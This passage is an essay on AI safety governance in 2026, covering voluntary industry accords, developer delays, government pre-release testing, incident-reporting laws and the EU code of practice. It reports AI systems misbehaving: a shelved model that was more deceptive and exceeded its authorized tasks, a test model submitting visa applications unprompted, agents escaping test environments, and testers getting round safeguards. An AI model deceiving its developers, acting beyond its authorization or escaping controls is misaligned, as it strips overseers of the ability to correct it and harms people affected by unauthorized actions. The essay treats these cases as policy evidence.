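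Londoño (2026) is more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute. He welcomes the accord as a path toward a self-regulatory standard, though he thinks it leaves important questions unanswered. He sees its flexibility, including the companies' freedom to choose their auditors, as an advantage, and thinks the FTC could punish a company that broke its public promise.

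Whether the FTC could use the accord depends on its wording. The signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has violated them. Its writer used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The firmest promise the writer found was that the companies "will meet regularly" to develop standards.

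The accord ends by stating that the controls and audits are critical and that the companies "are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This resembles a promise, but it's hard to enforce because no one has defined a robust control, so a company could probably defend almost any monitoring system as robust.

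Other critics doubt that the accord changes much. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* observes that the accord hardly goes beyond what the companies were already promising. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had recently said they would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in an interview with ABC News. The evidence from the 2023 commitments is more mixed, since some companies publicly carried out most of what they had promised.

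The December deadlines address part of the criticism. On January 1, anyone will be able to check whether a company has announced a roadmap, and it will be hard for a company to falsely claim that it has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having tested its controls. The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress does, the companies' early experience with them could be useful, whatever their reasons for signing.

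### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or shared limits on risk.

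On September 21, more than 20 countries called for a stricter alternative to voluntary commitments, with mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, according to The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* The United States, China, Britain, Russia and France did not sign the declaration, and seven weeks later France was backing voluntary commitments.

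OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Companies can choose which agreements to sign, so neither covers the whole industry, and a careful signatory still has to compete with developers that made different commitments or none.

### Delays that cost developers something

Developers have recently made some sacrifices for safety. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

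OpenAI's decision to give up a product launch is better evidence than any signed commitment. But the company was under unusual pressure. The Hugging Face attack was still in the news, the FTC investigation had reportedly been underway for months, and a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack that same week. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so the decision may have served both safety and profit. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests that the decision set the company back by weeks rather than years.

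Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by outside pressure or a faulty product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

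Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model that no rule required it to delay. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, had sometimes loosened or missed commitments that were still in force. A developer's published promises therefore seem to be a poor guide to how much restraint it will show. Its leaders' views at the time, and how far ahead they think the company is, may matter more.

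The delay may also have achieved very little. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The estimate depends heavily on their model of AI progress, but it is plausible that the postponement would be much shorter than the delay, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. The delay could still improve safety more than the estimate implies if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix its own security.

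One company's restraint does little to slow the industry, and a longer pause would hurt that company more as its rivals caught up or pulled ahead. Neither delay shows what a developer would do if safety required giving up a year or its lead. Amodei doesn't seem to think self-restraint is enough. In September, he wrote that the most effective way to slow down would be to regulate every American frontier developer, with mandatory transparency and outside audits.

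Developers could instead agree among themselves to slow down, but competitors who agree to limit their products may be breaking antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety reports that Amodei has asked for a narrow government waiver, and that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The Center suggests that the accord's provision for regular meetings might serve as such a waiver in practice, which could make it the most important part of the document. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to agree on delays could also use such an agreement to protect their profits. If the government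 grants a waiver, it will need a way to distinguish delays meant for safety from delays meant to protect profits.

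## How government finds out what a developer knows

Supporters of collaboration usually argue that it brings out information that compulsion can't. A company can answer a subpoena narrowly, as California says OpenAI did, but an engineer who trusts the regulator can bring up an odd result that nobody asked about.

### Why a company would volunteer bad news

Trust helps, but a company also considers what candor will cost. Suppose a developer finds a flaw that would cost it s if it told the regulator at once, and P if it kept quiet and the regulator found out anyway. If the chance of discovery is q, a developer that cares only about money will come forward when

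s < qP.

A developer that has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, and would lose $100 million if it were, will come forward only if doing so costs less than $10 million. A cooperative regulator lowers the cost of coming forward by going easy on companies that confess. An adversarial regulator raises the chance of discovery by searching, or raises the loss by punishing concealment. The two approaches can support each other, because leniency gives a company little reason to confess if it doesn't fear discovery.

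In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller's silence can reveal a bad test result. If buyers know that a seller has tested a product and could prove a good result, they will assume that a silent seller got a bad one, so almost every seller discloses. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this reasoning fails when buyers can't tell whether the seller has any results. Regulators face much the same problem with a developer's internal tests. If a rule required every developer to run a particular test, silence about the result would again be suspicious, even if publishing it stayed voluntary.

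### Pilots and nuclear operators

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how early they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the FAA because it could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the collecting. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may phone them for details. The analysts then remove the names and pass the lessons on.

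If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who filed a report within 10 days. It offers no waiver for accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or to anyone with another violation in the previous five years. People in aviation have filed more than two million reports.

Many of these reports describe events that only two people in a cockpit knew about, which no subpoena would have uncovered. But the reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. The method would also be harder to apply to AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but people in the field would quickly guess which of a handful of developers had lost control of an agent.

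The FAA offers airlines a similar deal, and it has gone wrong at least once. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the agency that it had missed mandatory fuselage inspections on 46 planes. In exchange for leniency, the airline was supposed to ground the planes immediately, but it kept flying them for about a week, and the FAA supervisor who had received the disclosure let it. Two FAA inspectors who had objected told Congress, and a year after the disclosure the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine.

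The nuclear industry also learned to share its near misses only after an accident. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could have much worse consequences next time, but the warning never reached other plants. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

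The power companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's history of it, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the executives' realization that an accident at anyone's plant could end the whole industry. INPO sends a team, including staff borrowed from other plants, to observe a plant for about two weeks. It grades the plant and tells the industry's chief executives how each of them did, which embarrasses the worst performers. The team members run reactors themselves, so they know where to look, and they can't fine anyone.

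The public doesn't see the grades. An advocacy group sued for reports that INPO had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could keep volunteered information secret if the company wouldn't normally publish it. The judges worried that companies would otherwise stop volunteering it. The ruling gave volunteered information more protection than information that companies had to provide by law, until a Supreme Court decision in 2019 narrowed the difference.

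Aviation and nuclear power don't rely on goodwill alone. Airlines must report accidents to federal investigators, and airliners must carry flight recorders. Nuclear plants must report serious events to the commission, often within hours, and the commission keeps its own inspectors on site. A plant manager who hides something from INPO therefore risks the commission finding it. An AI developer that hides something from an American tester runs much less risk of being found out.

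### Testing a model before release

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American pre-release testing agreements with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* explains that the agreements covered new models before and after release, and that the institute would suggest safety improvements in return. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. No statute requires any of the five companies to take part.

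The developer then provides a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST. A finished model might refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If testers had only that version, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the information or its safeguards were blocking it. Without the safeguards, they can measure what information the model can provide. They can then try to bypass the finished version's safeguards to see how easily someone could get that information.

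Evaluators from other parts of government can join CAISI's staff, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which a developer can't arrange by itself. A government weapons scientist can check a model's answers against facts that the company's engineers have no clearance to see, so the company may also learn from the testing.

CAISI shares its findings with the developer and runs a task force through which evaluators across government exchange information. By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But information doesn't always reach the officials who need it. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

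The public learns even less. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier. Most of the publicly known tricks that the American testers tried got around its safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

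Officials had withheld results before. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise that NIST helped run, with company representatives present. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards, but NIST never released the report. People familiar with the matter said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former staff member added that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden as well.

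The developer makes the final decision about release. CAISI can report a serious flaw, but it has no power to hold a model back. Other parts of the administration delayed some releases in 2026, and Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have little influence on what happened.

Testing is also moving away from CAISI. An executive order of June 2026 put a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and signals intelligence service, in charge of a process in which developers hand over models up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that such a review is reasonable in principle but objects that the government has published no criteria for it. Semafor's *View* is less concerned, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that early access is really useful for giving the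 government a head start on what is coming. If that's right, the process may serve national security well without the public learning anything about whether a model is safe to use.

### How much testing the money buys

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million. IFP priced every task the administration's AI Action Plan gives the center, after talking to people at evaluation organizations and comparing staffing at similar bodies.

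The $84 million covers much more than testing American models. It includes $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring AI progress around the world, and $24.6 million for developing new tests and standards. These two figures exclude computing, contractors and support staff. A minimal center would cost $26 million, and the White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. The center is short of money by any of these measures, but the gap between $15 million and $84 million exaggerates how far it is from being able to test models at all.

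Testing is slow. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or failed only because the question was faulty. AI agents make testing even harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, says older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

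### Britain's access

Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISI and has more than three times its staff, but it has no more power to demand access to a model. At the first AI safety summit in November 2023, several leading companies agreed to government testing. Politico reported the following April that most of them still hadn't given the institute access to their models before release. Anthropic then let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024. Time reported in 2025 that Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

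The institute has used its access well, giving the public both bad news about developers' safeguards and evidence that safeguards can improve. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the expert work required rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

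Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found flaws that nobody could publish, since some of its work is classified. But the British record suggests that developers will give a capable tester useful access, and even publicize its findings, without a law requiring it.

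That access still depends on other people's permission. In 2026, the Trump administration asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, then changed its mind. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders can't tell whether the American testing framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments, because the framework is secret.

### Duties to report

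The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. President Biden created it in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries important to defense. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, so a company could report less by testing less.

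Republicans and the industry called this an overreach. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* connects the order's absence to a dispute in 2026, when the government restricted Anthropic's models after Amazon found a way past their safeguards. One anonymous source familiar with the dispute thought that an agreed scale for the severity of such flaws might have prevented the restrictions. The old reporting duty would have supplied test results, not a scale, but officials who had been reading such results for two years would probably have been less surprised.

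States and the European Union have since created duties of their own:

| Law | What developers must provide | Can officials examine the model? |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty (2023 to January 2025) | Training activity, security measures and safety test results | No |
| California's SB 53 | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No |
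| New York's RAISE Act | Serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents; technical documents on request | Yes |

How much government learns from an incident law depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might not qualify, even though it would be the AI equivalent of United's near miss.

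Federal agencies have written a broader definition, but nobody has to use it. In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published 10 recommended practices for handling incidents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these cover any significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's controls. They also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of such an action but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

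A week earlier, the White House had told AI companies that they must report security incidents and fix the problems, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public website in August, and another in May. The White House called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Either Anthropic noticed the applications when they happened and did not disclose them for months, or it did not notice them, in which case a duty to report wouldn't have helped.

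Of the laws in the table, only the EU's lets officials investigate for themselves. The AI Office can demand the documents that developers have to keep, along with anything else it needs to check compliance. If these aren't enough, or if independent scientists warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model, request access to the source code and appoint outside experts to help. A developer that gives false answers or refuses access risks a fine. The Act allowed enforcement from August 2026, so there is little experience to judge these powers by. They are the closest thing in AI to the nuclear commission's right to enter a plant, but the office has no inspectors stationed at developers and must usually have some reason for concern before it examines a model.

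### The cryptography findings

The best recent example of a developer volunteering information concerns the encryption that protects banking, messages and most other internet traffic. In July 2026, Anthropic published two new attacks on encryption methods in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm.

Other results were more dangerous. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in cryptography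 now in use. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

No official could have demanded these findings, because nobody outside the companies knew there was anything to find. The government could also act on them. On December 2, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption standards, which use different mathematics. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

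But this information was easy to share. The weaknesses were in other people's mathematics and had always been there, so reporting them made the companies look capable and responsible. A developer that reports losing control of its own agents admits a failure, and possibly a violation. California alleges that OpenAI answered questions about such failures very differently.

Even in this case, candor had a downside for the companies, because the NSA asked them to pause their cryptography research or confine it to small teams that coordinate with the agency. VandeHei reports that it's unclear whether all of them paused. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets the joint statement as a sign that the two companies are still running tests. In the earlier formula, a request to stop work raises s, and a developer that expects one may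 say less next time. The FAA solved this problem by promising pilots leniency, but a government can't promise to ignore a threat to the world's encryption.

Without the secrecy, banks, hospitals and others could have started replacing their encryption months earlier, though an early warning might also have sent criminals looking for the weaknesses. The delay may well have been right, but outsiders can't check, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might gain from a weakness that stays open. There is no sign that this conflict of interest delayed the warning, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

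### What each route misses

Pre-release tests, which last a few days or weeks, measure what a model can do. They reveal little about how a company uses the model internally before anyone outside has seen it, or how often its agents have already escaped their limits. Incident reports cover these matters only when the company has noticed an incident and it meets the legal definition. Officials could fill some of the gaps by demanding documents if they knew which ones to name, but they would learn this mostly from the tests and reports. Companies can volunteer information on any subject, but they are least likely to volunteer what embarrasses them.

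Government mostly asks companies for information, whereas NASA's aviation safety reporting system asks pilots. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger. It doesn't help an engineer who left a gap in a test environment, saw an agent get through it, and doesn't want to tell their manager. An AI version of the aviation system would promise that engineer confidentiality and some leniency, and share the lesson with every other developer.

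It would also need a neutral body to collect the reports. CAISI could have been that body, since it has technical staff and can't punish anyone. But according to the Associated Press, officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, and an engineer may not want to admit a mistake to a body that answers to the president's advisers.

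## Writing safety standards together with developers

A government that learns about AI models mainly from their developers will struggle to write detailed safety rules on its own. It can instead have companies draft the rules, while keeping the power to reject them and punish violations. This approach is called enforced self-regulation, and it sits just above self-regulation on Braithwaite's pyramid of regulatory strategies for whole industries. The European Union has come closest to trying it with frontier AI, through a code of practice that developers helped write.

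### Braithwaite's proposal

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, started from the view that governments would never have enough inspectors, and that companies left to themselves would ignore rules that cost them much. His scheme has five steps:

1. The law requires each company to write rules for its own operations.
2. A government agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax. Citizens' groups and others can comment, and no company's rules may fall below the legislature's minimum.
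3. The company sets up an internal compliance group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors check that group's work.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
5. Breaking the approved rules is an offense, just as if the government had written them.

The duty to report being overruled was a compromise. In 1978, the FDA required drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality assurance units. Companies objected that the units' staff would write less frankly if officials could read their reports, and the FDA agreed not to request the reports routinely. Under Braithwaite's scheme, such reports would stay private only as long as managers acted on them.

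The case for the scheme rests partly on expertise. Braithwaite had interviewed more than 200 executives at 50 multinational companies, many of them drug makers. At one Australian plant, the government sent one inspector for one announced day a year, while the parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. Company inspectors could also do things that officials couldn't. One manager suspected laboratory staff of recording weak drug samples as full strength, so he slipped in deliberately weak samples to see whether they would notice.

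Braithwaite also expected company rules to change faster. When researchers discover a new hazard, an agency writing one rule for everybody has to hear objections from every industry affected. Under enforced self-regulation, willing companies could follow stricter rules immediately while the agency argued with the rest.

Rules for a single company can also be more precise. Many countries' laws require company accounts to be "true and fair", a standard so vague that a defendant can always find an expert to approve its methods. A detailed national rule wouldn't suit both a bank and a factory. But if a company has written down its own accounting method, a prosecutor only has to show that the company didn't follow it.

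Parts of the scheme already existed in 1982. American coal companies wrote their own mine roof-support plans, and a federal agency approved them. After an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company disregarded an approved plan, a roof fall killed a miner, and a court sentenced the official to 60 days in jail. But Braithwaite found no industry that combined all the elements, so the full scheme was untested.

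### The weaknesses he admitted

Braithwaite listed nine objections and thought he could answer most. Approving so many rule books would be expensive, but mine officials told him that most plans took only a couple of days, and unusual ones up to 30 days. Companies would face more paperwork but would no longer follow two sets of rules. He thought courts would probably accept privately written rules, since they already enforced some. He also considered whether different rules for different companies would weaken respect for the law, whether the scheme would give employers too much power over their staff, and whether managers could make employees obey.

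Three objections are more serious for frontier AI. One is that companies would find it easier to win over the agency. Activists will fight a weak national standard, but few will notice a weak permit for one company. Braithwaite therefore wanted some limits, such as the amount of dust in a coal mine, to be national and non-negotiable. AI has no equivalent of a dust limit yet, because there is no agreed way to measure the danger.

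Another problem is that companies would write rules with loopholes. Their lawyers would study the text more closely than any official could. Braithwaite conceded that he had "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies also find loopholes in government rules.

Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the compliance group's independence. Managers who can't fire its staff can still cut their travel or give them bad offices. Braithwaite replied that he had seen such groups win many internal disputes. At some drug companies, only the president could overrule the head of quality control, and had to do so in writing. No sensible president would take personal responsibility for a dangerous drug to save one batch. This is less reassuring for AI, where a company may lose its lead if its safety team blocks a new model.

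However, a government could examine the rules of a handful of AI developers far more carefully than those of thousands of mines.

### How the EU wrote its code

According to a European Commission summary, the EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risks", mainly the most capable models, to evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. The code of practice was meant to fill these gaps until formal technical standards were ready.

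The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that independent chairs and vice-chairs, rather than developers, wrote the text. The AI Office chose them to lead four working groups, and they had no financial interest in the outcome. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held separate workshops for developers.

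The first draft appeared in November 2024, and two more followed in December and March. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, about two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the companies with the most advanced models need the safety chapter. Two of its measures changed as follows:

| Measure | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
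|---|---|---|
| Risks that every company must assess | Six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; large-scale discrimination; automated AI research | Four: the first four on the earlier list. Companies must consider whether their models pose others |
| Publication | Companies publish their safety frameworks and reports on models, minus sensitive material | Companies publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

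The shorter list of risks is easier to defend than the change on publication. Large-scale discrimination is a serious harm, but it needs different tests from those for a model that might help build a weapon. The change on publication hurt outsiders more. The AI Office still receives the full documents, but researchers and rival companies may never see enough of them to notice a bad argument.

The final text is firmer than the Act in other places. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, whereas the code sets deadlines for first reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The code also requires companies to have outside evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

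### Who had the chairs' attention

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had been given privileged access. Developers met the chairs in their own workshops, while most other participants attended large online meetings where they could do little more than submit questions and vote on them. The groups argued that this had helped companies weaken the code.

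The Commission had announced the workshops before drafting began. It reasoned that developers were the ones who would have to follow the code, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants, who could also comment on every draft.

The complaint about unequal access is correct. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, confirm that only developers could attend some workshops, and describe the code as "substantially weakened" from earlier versions. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, took part in the drafting and favored stricter rules, but both writers call the developer-only workshops understandable and think the code was ready to use.

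It's harder to show that the workshops caused the weakening. Companies were also lobbying in public, and the Trump administration was criticizing the code. In the week before publication, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules. The chairs would have felt this pressure even if they had never met developers separately.

Still, the Commission's reason for meeting developers doesn't explain why it excluded everyone else. Companies know best what they can do, but they have an interest in exaggerating how hard a rule is to meet, as plastics manufacturers did when they called OSHA's vinyl chloride limit impossible. An independent engineer could have challenged such a claim more effectively at the workshop than after reading the minutes. Admitting outsiders might have made companies less frank about their weaknesses, but the Commission could have asked a few independent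 experts to sign confidentiality agreements.

### Who signed

Twenty-six companies had signed the code by August 1, 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Euronews, 2025). Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list.

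xAI's choice suggests that safety was not the most contentious subject. A company that objected to every European rule would hardly have volunteered for the chapter with the most demanding tests.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, down from 28 in an earlier version. The eight firms no longer listed are little known, and no leading developer has left.

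Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the law behind it either way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Officials will therefore still measure Meta, which didn't sign, against the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is overstated, though the Commission did make refusing inconvenient.

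The arrangement differs from Braithwaite's in that the Commission approved one code for the whole industry, and each company then writes its own safety framework to fit the code and sends it to the AI Office without having to wait for approval. The code requires companies to assign responsibility for checking their own risk management, but not to tell officials when managers overrule the people who do the checking.

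The code may also change more slowly than Braithwaite hoped. The AI Office must review it at least every two years and can do so sooner, but companies have to agree to each new version and can withdraw at any time. Officials can move faster by interpreting the existing text. The AI Office chairs a task force where companies that have signed the code discuss how to apply it. In July 2026, the task force discussed how to monitor models after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) drew on practices from other dangerous industries to advise companies on who should be responsible for risk.

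### The code since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, describes its approach until then as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office sent those requests, its first formal ones, in late August. Mätzler thinks they show that officials now expect companies either to have signed the code or to be meeting the commitments in its three chapters another way.

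Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that one set of questions went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. It covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and officials enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen said another set, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts that number above 30 and says these companies had stayed out of informal talks with the office. If so, companies that joined the talks have already benefited by avoiding the second set of questions.

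The code has done less to keep officials informed about incidents. On November 6, the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies had been filing the required reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Better monitoring would help, and the code gives officials a basis for demanding it.

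Virkkunen described information requests as the normal first step and investigations as a possible next one. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares (2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Enforcement began four months ago. Starting with information requests fits Braithwaite's pyramid, as long as companies believe harsher measures may follow.

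### When company policy becomes the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when companies have to interpret a vague law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it in detail. Employers responded with written policies and internal complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as protection against lawsuits. Judges then began to treat these procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, sometimes without asking whether the procedures worked. Edelman and her colleagues examined about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures.

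Edelman called this **legal endogeneity**, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to regulate. Companies can bring this about without lobbying, by settling on a practice before the authorities have decided what the law requires.

Developers' safety frameworks have followed a similar path, though more openly. Anthropic published the first in 2023 as company policy. Other developers copied the idea, governments made it a commitment at the Seoul summit, and the EU code and California's SB 53 turned it into a legal expectation or duty. The frameworks already had a standard form by the time lawmakers acted.

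The law has arguably raised the minimum standard. Some Seoul signatories never published a framework, but California's SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish one. It can also penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, which previously risked only embarrassment. The EU code requires frameworks to cover specified risks that some companies had left out. Lawmakers could hardly have written something better from scratch in 2023, when few of them knew what a dangerous capability test was.

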